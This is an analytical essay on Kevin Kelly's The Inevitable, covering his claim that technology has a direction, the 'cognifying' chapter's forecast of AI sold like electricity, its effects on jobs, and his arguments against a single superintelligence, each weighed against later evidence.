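# Kevin Kelly's The Inevitable and the idea of cognifying

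## Kevin Kelly and his claim that technology has a direction

Kevin Kelly is an American writer and editor who covers the culture around technology. In *The Inevitable* (2016) he described twelve trends that he expected to shape the next thirty years. One of them is "cognifying", his word for making a thing or a process smarter by adding artificial intelligence to it. The forecast rests on his older and more general claim that technology as a whole moves in a direction that nobody chose and nobody can hold back for long. Kelly developed this claim over two decades and three books, and any assessment of the AI forecast has to start with it.

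Kelly edited the *Whole Earth Review* from 1984 to 1990, when it was a small subscriber-supported journal that covered virtual reality and internet culture early. He helped launch *Wired* in 1993, was its founding executive editor until 1999, and still has the title Senior Maverick there. In his online *Biography* he describes himself as a founding board member of the Long Now Foundation, dating from 1995, and its current co-chair. An early foundation page, *Kevin Kelly*, introduced him simply as a board member. The foundation is a non-profit that promotes long-term responsibility, which Kelly, in *Over the long term, the future is decided by optimists*, calls an antidote to the short horizons of most organisations. Its main project is a clock intended to run for 10,000 years inside a mountain in western Texas.

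### Intelligence without a centre

*Out of Control* (1994) is about systems that behave intelligently although no part of them is in charge. The standard example is a beehive, where no single bee understands the colony's affairs, yet the colony finds food and regulates itself. Kelly generalised from hives, ant colonies and small robots to machines and economies, arguing that intelligence can arise from many simple parts that respond to their neighbours. This is usually called emergence. He advised building complex things out of simpler things that already work.

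Kelly returned to the book in *Still Out of Control* (2021), an essay on his blog The Technium that he revised in May 2026. He now thinks the book's best confirmation is the neural network, the technique behind the large language models (LLMs) that write the text in AI chatbots. A neural network consists of very many simple units, each of which adds up the numbers it receives and passes on a result. Training adjusts the strength of the connections until the network predicts well, and no programmer writes the rules it ends up using. Kelly calls such networks a "perfect example" of what he had described 32 years before. He also says they have worked much better than anyone predicted, himself included, and that he would now give them several chapters, where the original mentioned them only briefly.

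Kelly held this view before the AI boom. The 2021 text has the same passage on neural networks almost word for word, and the 2026 revision mostly adds the label "LLMs". He changed other parts of the essay more. In 2021 he thought his ideas essential to the internet "and especially to crypto", but the 2026 version of that sentence leaves out crypto. LLMs also fit his view only partly. No unit inside the network is in charge, but a company picks the training data, sets the training goal and runs the model in data centres it owns or rents. LLMs are therefore good evidence for Kelly's account of how intelligence can arise, but much weaker evidence for his enthusiasm about distributed power.

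### The technium

In *What Technology Wants* (2010), Kelly turned from how complex systems arise to where they are heading. On the day the book came out, he gave a short version of the argument at the Carnegie Council, which published it under the same title (Kelly and Myers 2010). He held up his mobile phone and said that it probably needed about a thousand other technologies to exist. Those technologies need others in turn. Kelly calls the whole interdependent system the technium, and in his definition it includes art, institutions and ideas as well as hardware.

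Kelly chose the word "wants" in the title of *What Technology Wants* to provoke, but he means something fairly modest by it. A plant wants light in the sense that it leans towards light, without being aware of it. Kelly says the technium tends in the same way towards greater complexity, diversity and specialisation, among other things. For example, the first hammer was used for every job, and later toolmakers made specialised hammers for bone, for wood and for each industrial trade.

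Kelly draws on evolution for two reasons. First, he believes that life has drifted towards complexity and specialisation for 3.7 billion years and that technology continues this drift by faster means, which gives the technium a direction much older than people. Second, he points to convergence, the repeated and independent appearance of the same solution. By his count, eyes evolved about 30 times, venomous stings about 20 times and flapping wings four times. He argues that unrelated lineages keep arriving at the eye because the physical world offers only a limited set of good solutions, and he expects inventors to keep arriving at the same solutions too.

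### The evidence from simultaneous invention

Different people often arrive at the same invention or discovery independently. Kelly's *Progression of the Inevitable* (2009), a long blog post, mostly lists such cases. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both went to the patent office about the telephone on 14 February 1876. Two astronomers, Adams and Le Verrier, independently predicted the existence of Neptune in 1846. Bell Labs gets the credit for the transistor, which Kelly dates to 1948, but two German physicists at a Westinghouse laboratory in Paris invented one two months later. Historians have listed 23 inventors of the light bulb before Edison.

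Kelly argues that most duplicate inventions never reach the record, because a researcher who learns that somebody else got there first usually drops the work. This is his reply to the objection that a few coincidences are bound to turn up among hundreds of thousands of inventions. He cites a 1974 survey of 1,718 American scientists in which 46% believed that others had anticipated their work once or twice, and another 16% three times or more. He also cites a study of patent disputes between near-simultaneous inventors, which found that in 45% of cases both sides could prove they had a working model within six months of each other.

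His other line of evidence comes from prehistory, when oceans kept peoples apart. The archaeologist John Troeng catalogued 53 innovations that arose independently in three regions of the Old World, 22 of which also arose in the Americas. Kelly compared the order in which they appeared and found a correlation of 0.93 across the three regions and 0.85 across all four. This comparison is the closest he comes to a test that could have counted against his claim. The correlations are somewhat weaker evidence than they appear, because the dates are imprecise and part of the order is unavoidable (nobody can make an axe before mastering blades). Kelly admits both points, but replies that some regularities, such as rock art always coming before sewing in his data, have no such explanation.

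From all this he concludes that the broad sequence of technology is fixed but the particular forms are not. Somebody was going to make an electric light, for example, but it didn't have to have a filament of carbonised bamboo. Kelly borrows the inventor Danny Hillis's image of a funnel, in which tens of thousands of people conceive of an invention, fewer than one in ten of them imagine how to do it, one in ten of those work out the details, and so on down to the single person whose version catches on. The closer an idea comes to being a product, the less predictable it is. The practical upshot, he writes in the book, is that "the character of each technology is up to us".

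### How much the evidence proves

The cases support the conditional claim that once an invention's precursors exist and enough capable people are working on the problem, someone will probably make it soon. Kelly's own authorities also treat the claim as conditional. He quotes the anthropologist Alfred Kroeber, who warned against thinking that the telephone was predetermined from the beginning of time. To conclude that the whole technium has a direction, Kelly also needs the precursors to be inevitable, and their precursors before them, with no point at which history could have gone another way.

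Some of Kelly's own evidence counts against such a strong reading. The psychologist Dean Simonton collected 1,546 cases of parallel discovery and counted how many people had independently made each one. The counts followed a Poisson distribution, the pattern that rare chance events produce when there are many opportunities for them. Kelly takes this to show that individual inventors are largely interchangeable. But a Poisson distribution also includes a share of possible discoveries that nobody makes. If each possible discovery has *m* finders on average in some period, that share is e<sup>−*m*</sup>, or about 37% for *m* = 1. Many of these would be found later, so the arithmetic does not refute Kelly, but it does mean that frequent duplication is compatible with a large number of inventions that nobody made, which a catalogue of inventions cannot contain.

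The blogger Jason Collins raises a similar doubt in *Kelly's What Technology Wants*, drawing on biology. Possible technologies can be pictured as a landscape in which height represents usefulness. Climbers will all reach the same peak if it is the only one, but they will also converge if there are many peaks and they start close together, because they will all climb the nearest one and never learn about the others. Inventors who share a science, an economy and a set of tools start very close together, so they could converge on the same technology even if there were other useful ones to find.

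Who would own an invention and how it would be used remained uncertain even when the invention itself was almost certain. For the telephone, accounts differ even on who reached the patent office first. Kelly has Gray ahead by three hours, while Brian Potter, whom (Roughly) Daily quotes in *Great minds think alike* (2025), has Bell ahead by a few. Western Union held the rights to Gray's version and fought Bell's company over them at a cost of millions of dollars, until the dispute ended in Bell's favour in 1879. The transistor fared differently in France and the United States. Westinghouse saw no French market for it and closed the Paris laboratory, while the United States was modernising its telephone system and invested heavily in semiconductors.

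Kelly tells the transistor story himself, along with a grimmer one about the atomic bomb. During the Second World War, six teams in four countries independently derived the formula for the critical mass of a nuclear chain reaction. Four teams treated it only as theory, two used it in experiments, and one of those two built the bomb. Kelly concedes that the particulars of how an inevitable thing arrives often matter more to us than the fact that it arrives. This is a large concession, because the particulars are most of what people want from a forecast.

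### Jerry Coyne's objection

The evolutionary biologist Jerry Coyne criticized the book in his *New York Times* review. He gave some credit to the evidence of parallel invention, but thought it had ordinary causes, since inventions build on one another and human brains are much alike. He objected mainly to the biology, writing that no law or force pushes evolution in one direction. Life became more complex on average because the first organism was simple and its descendants could hardly become simpler. Most living things are still microbes, and fleas and tapeworms have become simpler than their ancestors. If Coyne is right that evolution has no inherent direction, technology cannot inherit one from it.

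Coyne also objected that the wheel did not appear in the Americas or Australia until Eurasians brought it. (He meant wheeled transport, and knew about wheeled toys in Mesoamerica.) Kelly had discussed the missing wheel in his 2009 post, where he used it to show that the Americas had not simply borrowed their technology from the Old World. It does show that, but it is also a problem for his theory, because half the world failed to make a very useful invention. A reader of Coyne's blog replied that carts are of little use without large draught animals to pull them. This is plausible, but it defends the theory by adding another condition that local circumstances had to meet, and with enough such conditions the theory no longer predicts much. Coyne similarly complained that no evidence could ever disprove the theory, because Kelly holds only the "conceptual essence" of an invention to be inevitable,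 and anything can look inevitable in hindsight.

Kelly had briefly answered the point about biology before the review appeared. In *My NYT review of What Technology Wants* (2010), Coyne recounts that the journalist Robert Krulwich told Kelly at a New York Public Library event that most orthodox biologists see no inherent direction in evolution. "Well, they're wrong!" Kelly replied. At the Carnegie Council he said, more mildly, that biologists were slowly coming round. Coyne has the stronger position on biology, but Kelly's argument from parallel invention does not depend on evolution having a goal. Someone could drop the biology and still claim that inventions tend to arrive once their precursors exist.

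### The next thirty years

*The Inevitable* applies the distinction between direction and form to the future. Kelly writes there that the telephone and the internet were inevitable, but the iPhone and any particular internet company were not. In *The Technium* (2014), an interview with the website Edge, he had likened this distinction to the one between an embryo's growth, which passes through set stages, and mutation, which could go anywhere. He said that on a million planets with civilisations, pottery would come before electronics.

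Kelly gives all twelve forces names ending in "-ing" because he thinks of them as processes already under way. In order, they are: becoming (products that never stop changing), cognifying, flowing (goods that turn into streams and services), screening (reading and watching on screens everywhere), accessing (using things without owning them), sharing, filtering (choosing among too many options), remixing, interacting (immersion in virtual worlds), tracking, questioning (good questions gaining value as answers become easier to get) and beginning (the first stage of one network of all people and machines). Filtering, interacting and tracking depend on cognifying, because at the scale Kelly has in mind they all need software that can interpret what people do.

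The older argument supports some of the forces on this list better than others. Parallel invention is evidence about when a new device or idea first appears. Several of the forces concern what happens afterwards, such as whether people own things or rent them, how much they share, and who tracks whom. The 1876 and 1948 cases show that history can go more than one way on such matters of use and ownership. Cognifying involves both invention and use. Kelly's evidence supports the kind of claim that somebody would build capable AI, given fast chips and a great deal of digital text, but the claim that companies would sell it like electricity is about business and needs separate evidence.

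The historian David Nye, in *American Scientist* (2011), saw a political danger in this way of thinking, because there seems little point in regulating progress if it is inevitable. Yet Japan adopted guns and then gave them up for several centuries. Kelly still thinks people can steer a technology. In the Edge interview, he said they do this by using it and watching closely what it does, while prohibitions only postpone it. Japan could count as a postponement on this view, but a delay of centuries would achieve most of what anyone banning a weapon could hope for.

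Kelly expects a protopia, his word for a world that gets slightly better each year but, unlike a utopia, keeps producing new problems. In July 2026 he said he had coined the term in 2011. He attributes the improvement to choice. A stone hammer can be used to kill or to build, and he considers having that option a small net good that compounds. He put the yearly surplus at 0.1 percent in 2010 and at 1 percent in 2014. These figures are illustrations rather than measurements, since they imply doubling times of about 700 and 70 years.

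Many people who write about AI expect much more abrupt change. A superintelligence is an AI that greatly exceeds humans in practically every kind of thinking that matters. An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI ability caused by AI systems improving their successors, which then improve theirs. Kelly doubts that one general superintelligence is coming. In the 2026 revision of his essay, he wrote that "while we seem close", nobody had yet made an AI that could make itself smarter.

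## Cognifying: adding cheap AI to everything

Kelly published the first version of the chapter in *Wired* in October 2014, as "The Three Breakthroughs That Have Finally Unleashed AI on the World". Much of it reappears in *The Inevitable* almost word for word, though the article used the verb "cognitize" instead of "cognify". He begins with a visit to the IBM laboratory that built Watson, the program that won the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011. By 2014 IBM was running hundreds of copies of Watson on servers and selling access to them. Kelly typed in the symptoms of a disease he had once caught in India, and Watson correctly ranked giardia as the most likely cause. He thought AI in general would reach people as this kind of service.

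### Why AI revived

Researchers had been promising AI for almost 60 years, so Kelly had to explain why this time was different. He gives three causes in a passage that StartupNation reprinted from the book as *Wired Magazine Co-Founder Talks Major Artificial Intelligence Breakthroughs* (2016).

The first is cheap parallel computing. The units of a neural network all work at the same time, but an ordinary processor did one calculation after another. Graphics processing units (GPUs) do many at once, because video games have to recalculate every pixel on the screen many times a second, and by 2005 demand from gamers had made them cheap. In 2009 Andrew Ng and a team at Stanford realised that GPUs could run neural networks. Ng's cluster of GPUs took a day to run a network with 100 million parameters (the adjustable strengths of its connections), compared with several weeks on ordinary processors.

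Kelly's second cause is data. Even a child needs about a dozen examples to tell cats from dogs, he writes, and a machine needs far more. The web supplied them through search results, Wikipedia, tracking records and many other sources. The third cause is better algorithms, for which he credits Geoffrey Hinton, then at the University of Toronto. Neural networks work in layers. One layer might respond to an eye and the next to a pair of eyes with a nose, and recognising a face can take as many as 15 layers. Networks this deep were hard to train until Hinton found in 2006 that he could optimise them layer by layer.

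The first two causes have held up better than the third. Researchers largely dropped Hinton's 2006 method within several years, once they had enough computing power and data to train all the layers together. Kelly also couldn't have known about the two later steps that led to LLMs. In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, a network design that relates every word in a passage to the others in parallel and so makes good use of GPUs. AI companies then trained transformers to predict the next word across huge amounts of general text, and found that a single model learned to translate, summarise and program in the process, whereas Kelly had expected machines to learn from data one skill at a time.

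Kelly expected all three trends to continue, and they have. Fortune (2026) reported that Google planned to spend between $180 billion and $190 billion on capital investment in 2026, up from $31 billion in 2022.

### AI sold like electricity

Kelly had compared AI to electricity some years before the article, in *A New Kind of Mind* (2010). He predicted that AI would disrupt our lives hundreds of times more than electrification had, and that we would exploit it as we had exploited earlier kinds of power, by "wasting it on seemingly silly things". He explains the comparison most simply in his TED talk, *How AI Can Bring On a Second Industrial Revolution*. A farmer once made an electric pump by adding electricity to a hand pump, and somebody can now make a smart pump by adding AI to the electric one. Kelly says that repeating this a million times will bring about a second industrial revolution.

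A power station generates electricity, a grid carries it to anyone with a socket, and a meter measures how much they use. Buyers can use as little or as much as they want without understanding generators. In Kelly's analogy, data centres replace the power station, the internet replaces the grid, and the customer receives the result of some thinking, such as a diagnosis or a translation. Some customers are individuals, but many are businesses that build the AI into their own products, so most people use it as a feature of something else. Kelly's closest model was Amazon Web Services, the part of Amazon that rents out computing. He expected AI to be "supremely boring" because people notice a utility only when it fails.

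AI companies do now charge businesses for their models by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. In the TED talk, as insideHPC (2017) quotes it, Kelly said that anyone could already buy AI from Google at six cents for 100 uses. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that the price of a model as good as GPT-3.5, which ran the first version of ChatGPT, fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024. At the later price, a thousand-token answer costs less than an eighth as much as one use in Kelly's example, and the model can do far more.

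These figures are for a fixed level of ability, and the newest models cost much more. Customers have responded to lower prices by using more AI, as Kelly's remark about waste would suggest. According to Fortune, Google's systems were processing 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month in May 2026, nearly seven times as many as a year earlier.

Kelly was only partly right that AI would be boring. Most people first noticed modern AI as a chatbot they chose to talk to, not as an invisible service inside a pump. The large companies have since moved in his direction. John Bailey, who attended Google's developer conference in May 2026, concluded in *AI in the Everyday* (2026) that the next phase of AI was about ordinary tasks such as managing an inbox. In *Google Wants AI to Become Boring*, the blogger manasbihani cites Apple, which licensed Google's Gemini models in January 2026 to run its assistant Siri,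 reportedly for about a billion dollars a year. An iPhone owner who talks to Siri may not know which company supplies the AI.

### "Take X and add AI"

If anyone can buy AI, an entrepreneur doesn't need to invent any. Kelly therefore thought the business plans of the next 10,000 startups were easy to predict: "Take X and add AI." X can be almost any product or process. One of his examples is construction management software that accounts for weather forecasts, port delays and exchange rates as well as design changes.

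Photography is his example of an X that has already been through this. As a travel photographer in the 1970s, Kelly carried heavy cameras and glass lenses. His phone now takes pictures as good as theirs, because computation does much of what the glass did. A phone's tiny lens gathers little light, so a single exposure in a dim room comes out grainy. The phone instead takes a quick series of exposures, and its software aligns and averages them. The grain varies randomly between exposures while the scene stays the same, so averaging *n* exposures divides the grain by √*n*. Averaging sixteen exposures leaves a quarter of the grain of one. To get the same result from a single exposure of the same length, a photographer would need a lens that gathers sixteen times as much light.

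Kelly also imagined clothes that would tell a washing machine how to wash them. The machines on sale wash ordinary clothes and do the sensing themselves. In *How AI Washing Machines Are Revolutionizing Laundry Care*, Samsung describes a machine that detects the fabrics in the load and how dirty they are, then chooses how much water and detergent to use.

These examples support the recipe better than they support the comparison with electricity. The phone averages its exposures on its own chip, and choosing a wash cycle doesn't require a data centre either. In both cases the manufacturer builds the intelligence into the product and sells it once, as it would a motor. AI has spread to everyday things this way as well as over the network, but it is a utility only when it is delivered over the network.

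The recipe is also little help in predicting who will profit. If one pump maker can add AI for a few cents, its competitors can too, and the benefit goes mostly to people who buy pumps. A startup also needs something others can't easily copy, such as its own data or customers.

### Why Kelly expected a few large suppliers

Kelly thought the companies supplying the AI would have a more lasting advantage. He argued that an AI gets smarter as more people use it and that a smarter AI attracts more users, so a company that starts early grows too fast for newcomers to catch. He concluded that "an oligarchy of two or three large, general-purpose cloud-based commercial intelligences" would probably dominate.

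Kelly's main example was Google. At a party around 2002, he asked its co-founder Larry Page how free web search could make money, and Page replied, "Oh, we're really making an AI." Page had said similar things in public by then, as Quiroz-Gutierrez recounts in *In 2000 Larry Page said Google was ‘nowhere near’ the ultimate search* (2025). Kelly came to believe that Google was using search to improve its AI, rather than using AI to improve its search. Someone who searches for pictures of the Easter Bunny and clicks on the best one is teaching Google's AI what the Easter Bunny looks like, and in 2014 Google was getting 12.1 billion queries a day. He predicted that after ten more years of this Google would have an "unrivaled" AI, and that by 2024 its main product would be AI instead of search. In the book he changed the date to 2026.

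Measured by revenue, the forecast failed at the first date and looks set to fail at the second. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had revenue of $350 billion in 2024, including $198 billion from search and related advertising. Search revenue was still growing at 19% a year in the first quarter of 2026, according to Forrester's *GenAI Is Rebuilding Search, And Google is Still Winning*. The forecast holds up better if "product" means what people use. In May 2026 Google began using its Gemini 3.5 Flash model for the whole search bar, TIME (2026) reported, and a search now brings up a page with an AI-written summary and an option to ask follow-up questions. Kelly had treated search and AI as alternatives, but Google combined them and continued to sell advertisements.

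The prediction of two or three dominant suppliers appears to fit late 2026, when the strongest publicly available models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. But the feedback loop can't explain how these companies got there. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). Neither company existed when Kelly wrote his article, but Google's search engine already had 1.2 billion users. If users made an AI smart, newcomers could hardly have overtaken Google. IBM, whose Watson had so impressed Kelly, sold much of its Watson health business in 2022.

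The loop is weak because of how LLMs learn. Kelly wrote that whatever one copy of Watson learned would pass at once to all the others. But an LLM's parameters change only when the company trains a new version, not while people use it. The company may include customers' conversations in that training, but it can get most of the model's ability from text and practice problems that don't depend on customers. Money better explains why there are so few leaders, since few companies can raise tens of billions of dollars a year for data centres. Power stations are also expensive, so the comparison with electricity explains this better than the network effect that Kelly relied on.

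The leaders also have less power over customers than "oligarchy" suggests. Some developers release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best of these, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models, and that the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. A business that doesn't need the latest abilities can therefore use an open-weight model instead, which limits what the leaders can charge for anything but their newest models.

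### Where the comparison with electricity breaks down

AI models differ in what they are good at, how often they make things up and which requests they refuse, so a company that swaps one for another has to test its product again. A pump maker can change electricity supplier without altering the pump, because a kilowatt-hour does the same work whichever power station it came from.

Electricity also doesn't do anything by itself. The technologist Irving Wladawsky-Berger (2014) asked whether the new machines were sophisticated tools, like electricity and cars, or something radically different, and put both himself and Kelly "firmly in the AI-as-a-tool camp". That position has become harder to hold since companies began selling agents, AI systems that work towards a goal over many steps and can send messages, run software or buy things. Unlike someone using electricity, someone using an agent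 has to decide how much it may spend and who is responsible if it makes a bad deal.

Kelly has moved on from the tool view. In a talk in China on 22 September 2026, reported by the Chinese news site Sina (2026), he predicted that within five years 99% of AIs would not deal with people directly. Each person would talk to one or two assistants, which would call on hundreds or thousands of other agents to request prices, negotiate, place orders and pay. He also expected people to have an always-on agent, perhaps in smart glasses, possibly within three years. He said the relationship with such an agent would change from using a tool to something more like living alongside someone.

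The 99% forecast keeps one part of the utility idea, that AI works out of sight. It could come true without changing daily life very much, because the figure depends on how one counts. If a request to book a holiday starts a hundred agents that each run for a few seconds, then 99% of the AIs involved never interact with a human. Kelly also made a bolder claim, that within five years more money may flow through the agent economy than through the human one. That depends heavily on whether automated financial trades count, because software already places many of the orders in financial markets, where the sums are much larger than what people spend in shops.

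### Jobs, and the example of chess

The part of the chapter about work comes from an earlier *Wired* article, *Better Than Human* (2012). Kelly writes that 70% of American workers lived on farms two hundred years ago, and that machines have since eliminated all but 1% of their jobs. The farmers' descendants found work that the farmers could not have imagined. He expects automation to replace 70% of today's occupations before the end of this century, and people to move into new kinds of work again.

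He sorts the work into four kinds:

- **Jobs people can do but robots do better.** An autopilot can fly a Boeing 787 for all but about seven minutes of a typical flight.
- **Jobs people can't do but robots can.** A person has trouble making one accurate brass screw by hand, while a machine turns out a thousand an hour.
- **Jobs nobody knew they wanted done.** These appear only once machines make them possible.
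- **Jobs only people can do, at first.** The main one is deciding what else is worth doing.

Kelly expects machines to eventually take over much of the fourth group, which is why he adds "at first". People then have to keep thinking of new things to do, and he is confident they will. Meanwhile, he predicts, "You'll be paid in the future based on how well you work with robots."

Kelly's model for people working with AI is chess. After Garry Kasparov lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, he promoted matches in which human players could use computers. Kelly calls a human and a program playing together a centaur. The human considers the program's suggestions and occasionally overrules them. In a 2014 tournament open to all comers, centaurs won 53 games and programs playing alone won 42. Kelly wrote that the best chess player alive was a centaur called Intagrand.

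This was weak evidence even then. Kelly doesn't give the number of entrants of each kind. If centaurs and programs had been equally numerous and equally strong, chance would have produced a gap at least this large about 30% of the time. Chess programs have become much stronger since 2014. A human who overrules one today is far more likely to spoil a good move than to correct a bad one, and the centaur's advantage has almost disappeared. So in chess, the field Kelly chose as his model, working well with the machine was a valuable skill for perhaps two decades.

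Kelly's second point about chess, that the human game survived computers, has aged better. By 2014 there were more than twice as many grandmasters as in 1997, and the strongest of them, Magnus Carlsen, had trained with computers. But chess fans pay to watch people play, while an employer who wants an insurance claim processed usually doesn't care who or what processes it.

Young workers in jobs exposed to AI have fared worse in the United States and France, but the evidence so far shows neither the mass replacement nor the easy adjustment that Kelly describes. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France, in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young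 people* (October 2026), found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations, but the total number of employees had not discernibly fallen. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, as Head Topics reported in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026). Youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, so other factors may explain part of the gap in other countries.

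If AI is the cause, the pattern is hard to reconcile with Kelly's account. Young people are probably no worse than their elders at working with AI, so by his account they should be doing well. They may be losing out because beginners get the routine tasks, which are the easiest to automate. Beginners also learn enough from those tasks to notice when the machine is wrong, which the human in a centaur must be able to do.

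In his September talk Kelly described a newer arrangement than the centaur. His son and his son's friends, who are AI engineers, now manage six to ten agents each instead of spending their days writing code. They set the agents' goals and check the results. Kelly said that some heavy users of AI had become 20% to 30% more productive this way and were working longer hours.

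## Many kinds of minds instead of one superintelligence

Kelly expects AI to become many different minds, most of them unlike the human one. He sees intelligence as a bundle of separate abilities, such as deduction, spatial reasoning and long-term memory. Each possible mind combines these at different strengths, and he calls the whole range the space of possible minds. A squirrel, for example, can remember where it hid several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is dim in most other ways. The human combination evolved to keep one species alive on one planet, so Kelly places it in a corner of the space rather than at the centre.

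In *The Inevitable* he lists more than twenty minds that would each outdo ours in some way. They include:

- a mind like a human's that simply answers faster
- a slow, dim mind with an enormous memory
- a global mind consisting of millions of stupid ones
- a mind trained to improve one person's thinking and useless to anybody else
- a general problem-solver with no self-awareness
- a mind that can create a greater mind, which can create a greater one in turn

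The last entry describes an intelligence explosion, so Kelly's space of possible minds includes an outcome he doubts. He disagrees with people who expect it mainly about how likely it is.

Most of the list comes from *A Taxonomy of Minds*, an earlier post on his blog, The Technium, in which he jotted down types of mind and asked readers to send more. He assumed that "trade offs rule", meaning that a mind that is better in some respects has to be worse in others. But he also expected many of the new minds to be general intelligences, some superior to ours in many ways. By 2017 he was predicting that none would be general-purpose.

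### Artificial aliens and the soft singularity

In his 2015 Edge essay *Call Them Artificial Aliens*, Kelly argued that the most important thing about thinking machines is that they will think differently from us. He expected cheap AI to be everywhere, so being smart would no longer be enough, and innovation would come from thinking in ways that others don't. He also suspected that human thinking alone can't solve problems such as quantum gravity and dark matter, and that later problems might require hundreds of species of mind. In 2017 he added a precedent from aviation. Flapping wings inspired inventors, but the machine that flew had propellers on a fixed wing, which no animal has.

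Kelly predicted that people would have trouble accepting answers from an alien intelligence, and saw an early sign of this in mathematicians' unease about computer proofs. The leading models have turned out less alien than that, probably because companies train them on human writing. In December 2026 Anthropic posted a proof by one of its models that settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, December 2026) reports that the paper is five pages long and that the company's researchers were able to follow the argument and confirm it themselves.

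The singularity usually means the point at which an intelligence explosion makes the future impossible to predict. In the last chapter of *The Inevitable*, Kelly calls this the hard version and thinks a soft singularity is more likely. In the soft version, people and many kinds of machines become so dependent on one another that together they do things neither could do before. No AI becomes clever enough to enslave us, but we still can't foresee what people and machines will do together.

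Kelly made his fullest case against the hard version in *The AI Cargo Cult*, an essay published in the online magazine Backchannel in April 2017 and on his blog as *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*. The Backchannel title refers to islanders in Micronesia who saw aircraft deliver goods during the Second World War and later prayed for the planes to return. Kelly thinks that people waiting for a superintelligence may be doing something similar. He compares a superintelligence to an asteroid strike, a possibility that deserves some preparation but shouldn't govern policy on everything else. He bases his case on five claims.

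### Intelligence has many dimensions

Kelly asks how anyone would rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus from least to most intelligent. Zoologists have many measures of how animals think, but no single measure that ranks the animals. He concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept.

The conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose we score language, arithmetic and planning from 0 to 10, and a human gets (5, 5, 5) while a calculator gets (0, 9, 0). We can't rank these two, because each is better at something. But a system that gets (7, 9, 6) is better than the human at all three, and it would be odd to deny that it was smarter. Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, made the same point with baseball in *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, published by CITP, the university's centre for technology policy. Running, throwing and hitting are different skills,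 but every major league centre fielder is better than Felten at all of them.

Felten accepted that machines might overtake people gradually, one ability at a time. He also observed that superintelligence could exist even if all five of Kelly's claims were true, because it only has to outperform us.

Kelly's argument is stronger if there are many abilities and they vary independently. If two minds are equally good on average, each has an even chance of being ahead on any one ability, so the chance that a particular one of them is ahead on all *k* is 1/2<sup>*k*</sup>. This is one in eight for three abilities and about one in a million for twenty. A mind that beats another at everything would then be very rare, but not if abilities tend to rise together.

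AI models that do well on one kind of test seem to do well on others too. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) gave each model a single number for ability. It gave each benchmark, or standard test, one number for difficulty and another for how sharply scores rise with ability. A model's predicted score depends on the gap between its ability and the test's difficulty. This made it possible to compare models that had never taken the same tests, which would hardly work if skill at one kind of test were no guide to skill at another.

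The method assumes a single scale, so it can show that such a scale is useful but not that intelligence is really one thing. The scores might rise together just because each new model gets more computing power and more training in every skill that companies care about. That would not support Kelly's conclusion, because a company that can raise all the scores at once can build the system at (7, 9, 6).

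A reader of Felten's post raised a better objection on Kelly's behalf, which is that we know what skills a centre fielder needs but may not know what skills make up intelligence. Benchmarks cover only the abilities somebody has thought to test, so a model could outperform people on every benchmark and still lack something important.

### No mind is general-purpose

Kelly's second claim is that neither people nor AIs can be truly general. Engineers can't optimise everything at once, so a mind that tries to do everything will be like a Swiss army knife, worse at each task than a specialist.

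The neuroscientist Erik Hoel developed this into an argument based on the "no free lunch" principle. In its mathematical form, this principle is that all search methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem. But most of those problems have no pattern, and nobody will need to solve them. One method can therefore beat another on every problem that matters and still have the same average, because it does worse on the rest.

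The blogger Kaura answered both men in *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, which argues that trade-offs exist but biological brains sacrifice far more than they need to. A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, brain tissue uses a lot of energy, and nerve cells much smaller than ours would misfire at random. Evolution also shaped the brain for getting along in a group, which sometimes works against clear reasoning. An engineer building an AI can ignore most of these constraints. Kaura adds that people who are good at one kind of thinking tend to be good at others, the reverse of what a strict trade-off would produce.

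Events have supported Kaura's view. LLMs turned out to be good at many kinds of work, and Kelly himself describes the leading models as generalists in *Most Improbable Agent of You* (October 2026). He still thinks this makes them average, and specialised programs do beat them at some things, such as chess. But a general model can use a specialised program. A language model at (7, 6, 6) with access to the calculator at (0, 9, 0) becomes a system at (7, 9, 6), because the combination takes the better score for each ability.

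Kelly would call this combination a society of minds. He agrees that some of these minds will surpass us in many ways, but predicts that none will do everything better than we do. His evidence is that after 200 years of industry, no one machine can beat an average person at every physical task. But few manufacturers have wanted such a machine, whereas several of the richest companies in the world are trying to build an AI that can do any intellectual work.

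### Copying human thought is expensive

Kelly believes that only something very like brain tissue can think like a human at human speed. Some people infer that a computer could run a human mind, and then a faster and better one, because any general-purpose computer can in principle carry out any computation. Kelly replies that this principle assumes unlimited memory and time, while a real mind has to think fast enough to stay alive. He adds that growing brain-like tissue would be very expensive, and that there would be little reason to do it when people can already make a human in nine months.

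Kelly may well be right about an exact copy of the brain. Kaura concedes that imitating a brain in full, with all its noise and redundancy, would probably be inefficient. But a superintelligence doesn't have to be built that way. LLMs learned to write like people from human writing, without anyone copying a brain. So the inefficiency of brain emulation is a reason to expect powerful AIs to work differently from us, as Kelly already does, but not to expect them to be weaker.

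### Every ability has a limit

Kelly points out that temperature and speed have limits, and he assumes that intelligence does too. (He also lists space as finite, though cosmologists don't know whether it is.) He asks why the limit on intelligence couldn't be at our level or only slightly above it.

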